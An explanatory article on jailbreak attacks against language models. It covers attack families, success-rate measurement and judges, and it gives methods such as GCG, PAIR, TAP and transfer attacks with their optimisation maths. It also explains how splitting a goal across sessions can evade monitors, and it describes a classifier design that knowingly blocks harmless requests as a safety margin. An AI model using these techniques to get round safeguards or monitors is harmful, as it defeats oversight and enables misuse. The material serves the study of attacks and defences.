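# Three families of jailbreak attack: prompt optimisation, static decomposition and adaptive search

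## What a jailbreak is and how one is tested

A jailbreak is a way to get a language model to help with something its developer trained or told it to refuse. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons, in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, defines one as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints". The target model is the model under attack, and the harmful goal is what the attacker wants from it.

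As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. In prompt optimisation, an attacker tries one wording after another until a single prompt gets the model to reveal the ending. In static decomposition, the attacker writes a dozen innocent-looking questions about alibis and train times in advance, sends them all, and works out the culprit from the answers. Each of these small questions is called a sub-query. In adaptive search, the attacker asks one such question at a time and reads each reply before choosing the next. Researchers disagree about which of these methods deserves the most worry, and they argue largely from test results.

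Prompt injection often appears alongside jailbreaking, but it is a different attack. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim and the hostile text comes from a third party, through "browsing contexts, tool outputs, or web content" (The Prompt Index, *GPT-5 System Card Unpacked*). For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page of boot reviews in which the page's author has hidden an instruction to praise one brand. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies of prompt attacks and defences, traces prompt injection to models' failure to separate trusted from untrusted instructions. A jailbreak doesn't depend on that failure, because the request comes from the user. The remedies also differ. A provider can suspend a jailbreaker's account, but the account used in a prompt injection belongs to the person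 under attack.

### How a deployed model comes to refuse

A language model that has only been trained to predict text will comply with almost any request. Developers then give it safety training, using examples and ratings that favour declining dangerous requests. OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, it moved to what it calls safe-completions, where training rewards a safe answer and puts less weight on guessing the user's intent. It made this change because a question about biology or computer security can have a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A model trained this way may give a partial answer where an older one would have refused, which makes it harder to tell when an attack has succeeded.

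Guardrails are filters around the model that block individual prompts or answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. If a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model answers instead and Anthropic notifies the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This blocks some of ordinary users' work, but it creates a "safety margin", so a request that only just gets past the classifiers is still very unlikely to be harmful.

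A monitor checks a whole conversation or an account's history, not just one exchange. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's current safeguards include action against the person making the requests as well as checks on each answer.

Most safeguard tests cover only the model. GovAI, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, points out that they tend to omit access controls and post-release monitoring, and that the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its own model-level figures for GPT-5.5 and expects fewer violations in real use. An attack that beats safety training in the laboratory may therefore still fail against the product, because the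 test score doesn't account for safeguards such as a monitor that would have detected thirty related questions.

### What the attacker has

Hong and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the output or retrain the model to stop refusing. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. A gray-box attacker falls in between, with a few extra signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. Guardrails and monitors normally run on the provider's servers, so someone running the weights at home faces neither. Davies reported much less progress in defending models whose weights attackers can manipulate in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work breaking models' safeguards. An attacker can also combine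 white-box and black-box access by working out a prompt on an open model and then sending it to a closed one, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call a transfer attack in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

The query budget is the number of calls to the target model that an attack is allowed to make. Published counts are hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues, for example, warn that theirs may include calls to helper models and judges.

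An attacker may also have a weak model, less capable but without safeguards, to write and revise prompts or do parts of the task. Hong and colleagues held one attack and one target model fixed, changed only this helper model, and saw success range from 27% to 61%. The best helper was Vicuna-13B, an old chat model with little refusal training. GPT-5.2 is far more capable but reached only 42%, partly because it refused to help on 14% of the tasks. If the weak model could have reached the harmful goal alone, the jailbreak gained the attacker nothing, so some researchers measure misuse uplift, the difference that the target model's help makes.

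### How a test is run

A test needs a list of harmful goals, an attack, a target model and a judge. The attack turns each goal into one or more prompts, the target model replies, and the judge, a person or a program, marks each reply as a success or a failure. The attack success rate is the share of goals with at least one success within the budget. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

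$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of goals, $q_i$ is one goal, $y_{it}$ is the target model's reply on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. $K_i$ is the number of tries spent on that goal, never more than the budget $K$. Despite its name, the rate counts goals and not attacks. Forty-nine failures followed by one success make a full success.

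A success rate means little on its own. In an invented example, testers try to get two models to reveal the endings of 100 detective novels, with ten tries per novel. Model A reveals every ending on the first try, while Model B refuses nine times and reveals each ending on the tenth. Both score 100%, but with a limit of nine tries, B would have scored 0%. If the provider suspended accounts after five refusals, B would never reveal an ending.

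The judge above passed any reply that was not a refusal. A stricter judge passes only replies that name the culprit, which it finds for 40 of the novels with A and 90 with B. A's other replies say only that the ending is surprising, however often the testers ask.

| Model and judge | 1 try | 9 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, any non-refusal passes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, any non-refusal passes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
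| A, reply must name the culprit | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B, reply must name the culprit | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Under the strict judge, B is safer than A with one try but much less safe with ten. The choice of goals can also distort the leak rate. If 20 of the novels name the culprit on the back cover, and those novels account for half of A's 40 leaks, A gave away 20 real secrets out of 80, or 25%.

### Budgets, judges and goals in published results

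Real comparisons go wrong in all these ways. If each try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance per try, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, even though the attack itself has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 responses per goal in which to succeed and the rival had only one.

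They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without any attack, repeating each one unchanged fifty times with randomised sampling, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier benchmark had scored 88% on that model. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but an attack that uses many tries should beat plain repetition before anyone credits its design. The formula does not show how adaptive search compares, because each try in adaptive search depends on the ones before it.

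Judges have improved from a low base. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, recounts that early studies counted a reply as a success if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues scored a translation-based attack in two ways. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies against a written rubric. They read the 50 selected replies from one target model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

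The rubric came from StrongREJECT, a widely used grading scheme. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625 and passes. Nothing in the rubric tests whether the answer is true, so it can miss the jailbreak tax, the accuracy that a model's answers lose through the jailbreak itself.

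Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 replies. The best was JADES, which splits the harmful goal into weighted parts and grades each one. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. JADES's developers had built that dataset, but JADES also came first on a second dataset, built by a competitor. The second dataset was harder because it left out refusals, and more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes on it were failures according to the human labels.

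A judge with good average accuracy can still give misleading success rates if its errors fall unevenly. For single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The result can also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Hong and colleagues gave one classifier the same saved replies twice. It marked 3% to 18% as harmful when given the original goal, and 83% to 94% when given the attack's rewritten prompt.

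Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" requests that the earlier benchmark used as goals and found one asking how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten requests under political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. This helps explain why models had answered 31% to 52% of the list without any attack.

One sensible response is to report how much a model's score changes under attack. MLCommons scores each model with and without attacks, using the same judge, and calls the difference the resilience gap. Across 39 text models, the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. But the gap can also mislead, because a model may fail to understand an attack rather than resist it. In Hong and colleagues' tests, Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of direct requests but to only 24.8% on average under black-box attacks, partly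 because it could not understand some of the rewritten requests.

### One bad answer and a universal jailbreak

A single harmful answer may be of very little use to someone who needs dozens of accurate ones to cause harm. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe that a person can reuse throughout a long process. In the detective example, it would be a trick that gets the ending of nearly any novel rather than just one.

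Testers often measure universal jailbreaks by the effort needed to find one. Davies's team needed about 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Davies admits that time is a rough measure, and it varies by subject within a single model. One model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The team had broken every model it had tried. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of paid outside testing of Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short first attempt.

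The distinction mattered in June 2026, when Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor and that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and the industry had no agreed severity scale for checking that judgment.

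In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could get hold of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools gets the lowest grade, however often it works. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating, which covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

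## How jailbreaks are sorted into families

Researchers deciding which attacks to test for, or which defence to build, usually sort jailbreaks by how they work rather than by severity, meaning what the attacker gains. The division into prompt optimisation, static decomposition and adaptive search comes from *The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025 and then at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The paper's main purpose is to present a new adaptive attack, so Wei, Niu and colleagues had a reason to favour that family.

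They picture a jailbreak as a route across a map, from the harmful goal to the answer the attacker wants. The points in between are smaller pieces of knowledge, each made up of a question and its answer. An arrow runs from one piece to another if the attacker needs the first to ask for the second. This kind of map is called a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the same point. Several routes may lead to the same answer.

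Prompt optimisation tries to reach the attacker's goal in a single step, while static decomposition follows one sequence of steps fixed beforehand. Adaptive search discovers possible steps as it goes and tries another route when one is blocked.

Wei and colleagues make two claims against static decomposition. The first is that a fixed chain of questions is brittle, because a single refusal stops the attacker from reaching the end. The second is that splitting a specialised goal into the right questions, in the right order, requires expertise, and an attacker with that expertise could probably manage without the model.

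Both claims rest on assumptions that may not hold. A refusal makes the plan fail only if every step is necessary and there are no spare questions. The argument about expertise works only if knowing what to ask is almost as hard as knowing the answers, which is often false. For example, a doctor can write a questionnaire for new patients without knowing anything about the next person who will fill it in.

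### One city out of 1,024

A harmless example shows these differences. Suppose an assistant knows which of 1,024 listed cities a company has chosen for its next office. The developer has told it never to name the city, but it may answer ordinary questions about the place. The attacker has the list and an atlas. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 students to attack a small language model. One of the nine tasks was similar to this example, in that students had to make the model reveal a hidden word.

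An attacker using prompt optimisation keeps rewording one message until the assistant names the city. Replies that don't name it are useful only as hints about which wordings work better.

With static decomposition, the attacker writes a list of yes-or-no questions before sending any of them, such as "Is the city on the coast?" and "Does it have more than a million people?" Since $k$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ cities, identifying one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cities takes at least ten questions. Ten are enough only if every city would produce a different pattern of answers. The attacker could arrange this by numbering the cities from 0 to 1,023 in binary and asking about one digit at a time. Ordinary geographical questions are less efficient. For example, far more cities lie north of the equator than south of it, so asking about the hemisphere usually eliminates only a few.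 A fixed list of natural-sounding questions would therefore have to be longer than ten.

In adaptive search, the attacker asks whether the city is on the coast, crosses out the cities that don't fit, and then looks for a question that splits the rest evenly. If the assistant won't discuss population, the attacker picks another question that splits them about as evenly. The attacker still needs at least ten questions to guarantee finding the city, because they can't count on a yes-or-no answer to remove more than half of the candidates. Feedback makes suitable questions easier to find, because each one only has to split the remaining cities, while ten questions chosen in advance have to work together on the whole list.

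The example also shows that adaptive search, as Wei and colleagues describe it, combines reacting to answers with learning from the target model what to ask next. An attacker with a good atlas could prepare a complete flowchart in advance, with a different next question for each possible answer. The flowchart would contain $1+2+4+\dots+512 = 1{,}023$ questions, and the assistant would receive ten of them. This attacker would react to every answer but would need to know all the relevant geography beforehand. Wei and colleagues are mainly thinking of an attacker without an atlas, who has to get the geography from the assistant too.

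Wei and colleagues mention other cases in between: systems that remember which questions failed, and one that plans like a static attacker but revises a question after a refusal. In the city example, the latter could be someone who goes through the original list in order, rewording any question the assistant declines but ignoring what the answers reveal.

### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Most other researchers sort jailbreaks differently, and a few attacks are useful for comparing their schemes. GCG uses a model's internal calculations to choose a string of text to add to a request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. TAP does much the same but tries several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo moves a conversation towards a harmful goal in small steps.

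In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted 17 attacks by how the attacker makes the prompt. They first checked whether the attack changes the forbidden question at all. One attack doesn't, and instead alters the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other five classes cover:

- prompts that people have shared online
- disguised prompts, such as translations into a rare language
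- automatic variations, usually on an existing prompt
- prompts that the attacker revises in response to feedback
- prompts from a model trained to write them

This scheme is good for predicting how well an attack will work against filters. Attacks that start from existing prompts tend to produce many similar ones, and a single filter cut the success rate of the strongest such attack to 0%. PAIR and TAP, which Chu and colleagues put in the feedback class with GCG, produce more varied prompts, and their success rates stayed above 15% with all eight tested defences in place. But all 17 attacks use single prompts, so the scheme has no class for attacks that spread a goal over several messages.

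Giarrusso and colleagues were more interested in why a prompt works on the model. Their seven families are impersonation, claims of special privileges, persuasion, overload, disguise, conflicting goals and planted data. Splitting a request into fragments is one entry under overload, close to burying the request in a very long prompt. The scheme is meant to help train and test detectors. The team used it to label 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, because labels for the kind of harm are little use partway through a conversation in which nothing harmful has appeared yet. A label such as "persuasion" can mark the attempt to steer the model at that point, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the attacker planned the message in advance or wrote it after reading the model's last reply.

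Sorting by access is more practical, since a developer can use it to see who could run an attack. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first groups attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box. GCG is white-box, so an ordinary customer of a closed model can't run it on that model directly. PAIR is black-box, so anyone with an account could try it. TAP needs no more access than PAIR, but *TeleAI-Safety* lists it separately as a "structured search" because it switches partway through from sorting by access to sorting by strategy. Researchers also sometimes disagree about the access an attack needs. *TeleAI-Safety* calls AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, a gray-box attack, while *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as white-box.

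Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, object that most classification schemes describe how an attack runs but not why it works. They sort 43 methods by the weakness each one exploits, such as thin training data in some languages or a model's limited attention over long inputs. If they have identified the right weakness, it suggests a remedy, such as more safety training in the languages with little data.

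In PAIR, only the attacking model sees the conversation history, according to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the attack. The target model receives each new prompt with no memory of the earlier ones, so the growing history can't be what distracts it. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless cite that growing history as their reason for classing PAIR partly as an attack on attention.

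*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) probably offers the most useful scheme for someone building a monitor. It sorts 45 attacks that use more than one message by how the attacker spreads the harmful goal. The attacker may escalate gradually within a conversation, revise the strategy, explore several branches, or divide the goal among separate sessions. The category indicates how much a monitor has to read. A monitor may be able to detect gradual escalation by reading one full conversation, but it can detect a goal divided among ten sessions only if it can link them. Decomposition appears in two places in this scheme, depending on whether the attacker asks all the sub-queries in one session.

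An attack can belong to several of these four groups, and Hong and colleagues likewise give each attack every label that fits. They classify decomposition as a change to the prompt, alongside synonyms and translation. Xu and colleagues assign each attack only to the type that describes its dominant mechanism, which makes tables simpler but hides the fact that many attacks combine mechanisms.

Careful readers can disagree about how to classify an attack. Two reviewers on Li and colleagues' team labelled the 45 attacks independently and agreed on 40. Most of their disagreements were about whether the attacker changed strategy during the attack or while preparing it, and whether separate branches formed a coordinated search. The first question is very close to the one that separates static decomposition from adaptive search.

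### What the attacker looks for, and whether the attack reacts

The three families differ in whether the attacker looks for one prompt or uses a set of queries, and in whether the attack changes in response to the target model. These two differences are easy to confuse because an attack with many messages looks interactive. Multi-turn attacks "permit later prompts to depend on earlier responses", as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, puts it, but they don't require this dependence.

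The research organisation FAR.AI has a workable test for the second question. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call an attack dynamic if it searches repeatedly against the live target model and changes according to the model's replies or internal signals. An attack is static if a language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's reply, or if the attacker sends a series of messages scripted in advance. Timm and colleagues left dynamic attacks out of their tests because repeated searches cost too much to run at scale.

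Putting the two questions together gives four groups:

| | Does not react to the target model | Reacts to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for or uses one prompt | Template attacks | GCG, PAIR, TAP |
| Uses several queries | Static decomposition, scripted follow-ups | Crescendo, adaptive search |

A template attack puts the request inside a ready-made text. Finding that text may have taken a long search, but an attacker who reuses it unchanged isn't searching.

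Wei and colleagues class PAIR and TAP as prompt optimisation, even though both depend heavily on feedback, because they use it to search for one prompt that gets the whole answer. When PAIR fails, the attacking model gets the failed prompt, the target model's reply and a judge's score, and it writes a better prompt. In the city example, PAIR might learn from a refusal that a certain wording sounded suspicious, but it would not collect the fact that the city is on the coast and combine it with other facts.

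GCG responds to a model's internal signals rather than its written replies. Chu and colleagues count this as feedback too, and compare it to control engineering, where a system corrects itself by measuring its error. But GCG's place in the table depends on which model is the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the string on an open model and then sends it to a closed one. GCG gets feedback only from the open model, so against the closed model it is equivalent to a template.

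Some attacks use very little feedback. Suppose an attacker sends up to a hundred random rewordings of a request, stopping at the first that works. The replies determine when the attacker stops but don't affect the next rewording. Xu and colleagues classify Best-of-N, an attack of this kind, as needing feedback. Under FAR.AI's test it is arguably static, because repetition alone doesn't make an attack adaptive.

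Crescendo is the hardest attack to classify. Each message depends on the previous reply, so it belongs on the right of the table. But its early messages mainly prepare the target model for a later request, and the model eventually gives the harmful answer itself. In adaptive search, each reply supplies part of the answer and the attacker combines the parts. In the city example, a successful Crescendo attack would end with the assistant naming the city, whereas adaptive search could let the attacker work out the name without the assistant ever mentioning it. A guardrail that scanned replies for the name would have a chance of stopping the first attack but not the second. Wei and colleagues class two other conversational attacks as prompt optimisation, so they would probably put Crescendo there too.

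The table helps readers interpret experimental comparisons. If adaptive search beats PAIR, the advantage may come from splitting the goal, since both methods use feedback. If adaptive search beats static decomposition, the advantage may come from feedback, since both split the goal. PAIR and static decomposition differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Even the first two comparisons need the same query budget, helper model and judge for both methods.

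### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Security researchers used the phrase "adaptive attack" in a different sense before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. It became common in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that cause a model to misclassify them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an attacker who takes advantage of knowing how the defence works. This definition doesn't require the attacker to read the model's replies during the attack.

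In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of adaptive attack, because it must be carefully tuned to each defence. Adaptive search, by contrast, can run automatically from start to finish, with one language model choosing the questions for another.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the older meaning of "adaptive attack" to language models. They define an adaptive attacker as one who changes strategy to counter a particular defence's design and uses considerable resources to do so. They say that running GCG or TAP as published, with modest resources, doesn't qualify. TAP can therefore fall outside the definition even though it revises its prompts after every batch of replies.

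The city example shows that an attack can be adaptive in one sense but not the other. Suppose an attacker learns that the guardrail blocks any message containing the word "city", writes a full list of questions about "the place" instead, and sends them all before reading any replies. This is an adaptive attack in the older sense, but it is also static decomposition. A program that chooses each question based on the previous answers, with no information about the guardrail, is doing adaptive search, but this isn't an adaptive attack as Nasr and colleagues use the term.

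Attackers often both adjust each attempt in response to the last result and tailor their method to the defence. Nasr and colleagues describe their attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes something, scores the result and updates the next attempt, and they also choose and tune the loop for each defence. But a company that says its monitor withstood adaptive attacks could mean that the testers had studied the monitor, or only that they responded to the model's outputs. Testers who had never seen the monitor's design may have missed a weakness that is obvious from the design.

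## The view that jailbreaking is a search for one prompt

An attacker can influence a chatbot only through what they send it. A role-play story, a string of gibberish and a polite request all reach the target model as sequences of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The model refuses some sequences and answers others. On this view, finding a jailbreak is an optimisation problem in which the attacker needs an efficient way to find a prompt that works.

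This view also applies to conversations, because the target model processes the whole exchange again before each reply. Ten messages and the replies between them amount to one long prompt. The view fails when the attacker spreads questions over separate sessions, because the target model then never receives them together.

The case for treating this as the main threat rests mostly on scale. A program can run the search, so the attacker needs computing time rather than skill at manipulation, and anyone can reuse the prompt it finds. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models in this way, using an uncensored open model to write prompts for 7,826 harmful goals. Without help from a human expert, the attacks drew between 620 and 1,315 harmful answers from each model.

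Researchers can also compare searches by giving them the same goals, judge and query budget. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them against the same ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time on six or more models, and the strongest passed 90% on as many as eight. A developer can run the same searches before releasing a model and after every change. But measured success rates depend on the judge. When Chen and colleagues had 19 automated judges score GCG's results against one small model, the rates ranged from 0% to 95%.

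### The problem in symbols

Chen and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the prompt most likely to get a reply that breaks the developer's policy and also gives the attacker what they asked for. Both conditions matter. If the goal is the ending of one novel, a reply that gives away a different novel breaks the policy but is no use to the attacker. With a judge that checks both conditions and a limit on queries, the problem is

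$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \Pr\big[J(q, M(x)) = 1\big] \quad \text{using at most } K \text{ calls to } M$$

where $q$ is the harmful goal, $x$ is a prompt, $M(x)$ is the target model's reply, $J$ is the judge and $K$ is the query budget. The formula uses a probability because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The search is difficult because the judge's verdict is either 0 or 1. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 works. An attacker who tries 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, and cannot tell from 100 refusals where to look next. A useful search therefore needs another signal that improves before the attack succeeds. The main methods differ largely in which signal they use.

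| Method | Access needed | Signal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Prompts and replies | None | Developers learn to recognise the wording |
| GCG | The model's weights | Probability of an agreeable opening | Unnatural text, local optima |
| PAIR | Prompts and replies | The reply's text and a judge's score | Rewrites that wander, false successes |
| TAP | Prompts and replies | Scores for competing prompts | No basis for choosing when every score is low |
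| Evolutionary search | Replies, sometimes probabilities | A score for each prompt in a group | Prompts become near-copies of one another |

### How each method finds its next prompt

The ready-made text in a template attack may be a role-play scene or a coded message. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the program picked one of eight disguises at random at each step and applied it to the original request, so a refusal had no effect on the next choice. The main weakness of template attacks is their fixed wording. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes early tests in which well-known templates worked on several models, but many contained the same distinctive names, which a filter could have looked for.

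GCG (2023) adds a suffix, a string of tokens, to the end of a harmful request. The attacker picks an agreeable opening for the reply and searches for a suffix that makes this opening likely, guided by the probabilities that the target model assigns to each possible next token. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), this builds on the observation that a model will often go on to answer if its reply begins by agreeing.

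*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the mathematics. The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones already in place. Taking the negative logarithm gives a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\big(y^{\star}_{m} \mid q, s, y^{\star}_{1:m-1}\big)$$

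Here $s$ is the suffix, $q$ is the request, and $y^{\star}_{1}, \dots, y^{\star}_{M}$ are the tokens of the opening.

Suppose the opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.004 and the loss is about 5.5. If changing one token of the suffix raises the first probability to 0.02, the product doubles and the loss falls to about 4.8. The target model would still almost always refuse, and the judge would still return 0, but the attacker now knows that the change helped.

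GCG can't try every suffix, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ suffixes that are ten tokens long. Instead, at each step it shortlists replacement tokens using the gradient, which estimates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. It then runs a sample of the altered suffixes through the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It has to run them because replacing a whole token isn't a tiny change, so the gradient's estimate can be wrong.

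This method can get stuck at a local optimum, a suffix that no single replacement improves even though changing two tokens together would. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), two of three suffixes optimised on a Llama 2 model failed to produce a harmful reply to any of the requests used to optimise them, even after 24 hours of searching. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested a variant that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape such a point. Its results were competitive but depended strongly on how the researchers tuned it.

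The loss also doesn't reward readable text, so GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a filter can look for text that is too improbable to be ordinary language. The loss covers only the opening of the reply, and a model can begin agreeably and then say nothing useful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that judging replies by their openings consistently overstated GCG's success.

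PAIR avoids gibberish because a second language model writes its prompts in ordinary language. That model can't measure the target model's probabilities, but the wording of a refusal may help it revise the prompt. If an assistant refuses to reveal a novel's ending because it would spoil the book, the second model can write a prompt from someone who claims to have read it already. In early tests, PAIR needed a few dozen queries to find a jailbreak, while GCG needed orders of magnitude more. PAIR succeeded on 73% of goals with Gemini and 50% with each of two GPT models, but had little success with Llama 2 and Claude.

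A clue is much less precise than a gradient, so each rewrite is partly a guess. Xu and colleagues used PAIR to write ten prompts for each of twelve questions. For nine of the questions, some prompts worked and others failed.

PAIR can also stop too early, because it relies on a judge to detect success. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) ran PAIR on 50 goals against each of two models. PAIR reported 8 successes on one model and 12 on the other, but only 5 were real on each. When a defence responded to attacks with harmless replies that the judge would mistake for successes, PAIR reported 43 and 47, and none were real.

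The choice of rewriting model matters as well. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested over 600 pairings of an attacking model and a target model, using PAIR, TAP and two other attacks. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. Success rose steadily with the attacking model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, and fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. If the pattern holds, a human attacker will become less effective as target models improve, but each new open model will give attackers a better tool against systems already in service.

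TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, reduces the risk of using all its queries on one poor idea. Suppose the program keeps two prompts after each round and writes three new versions of each. It sends all six to the target model, scores the replies, keeps the best two prompts and repeats the process. This works only if the scores reflect which prompts are more promising. If the target model refuses all six in the same words, the program has little basis for choosing among them.

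*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate of up to 94% for TAP against GPT-4o with 30 queries. But TAP's branching search doesn't always beat PAIR's single sequence of rewrites. In Chen and colleagues' tests, TAP succeeded on 56% of goals with GPT-5 and PAIR on 14%, whereas with OpenAI's older o1 model, TAP succeeded on only 10% and PAIR on 52%.

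Evolutionary search scores a group of prompts, drops the worst, and makes new ones by altering the survivors or combining parts of two. GPTFuzzer starts with human-written templates and needs only the target model's replies. AutoDAN scores prompts with the model's probabilities, much as GCG does, but keeps the prompts readable. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that this readability gets AutoDAN past filters that look for improbable text. The usual risk with evolutionary methods is that one early success produces so many descendants that the group loses its variety and the search stalls at a local optimum, as GCG's can.

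### Using a prompt from one model on another

Transfer attacks extend GCG to closed models. Peng and colleagues write that the original GCG work reported that its suffixes transferred to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

It is surprising that gibberish tuned to one model should work on another at all. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the refusal direction. To find it, researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processes harmful requests and harmless ones. They then subtract one average from the other:

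$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations for a harmless request can make the model refuse it, and subtracting $v$ makes the model less likely to refuse a harmful one. The suffix push measures how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v \rangle$$

The term in angle brackets measures how strongly the activations point in the refusal direction. If a request scores 8 alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

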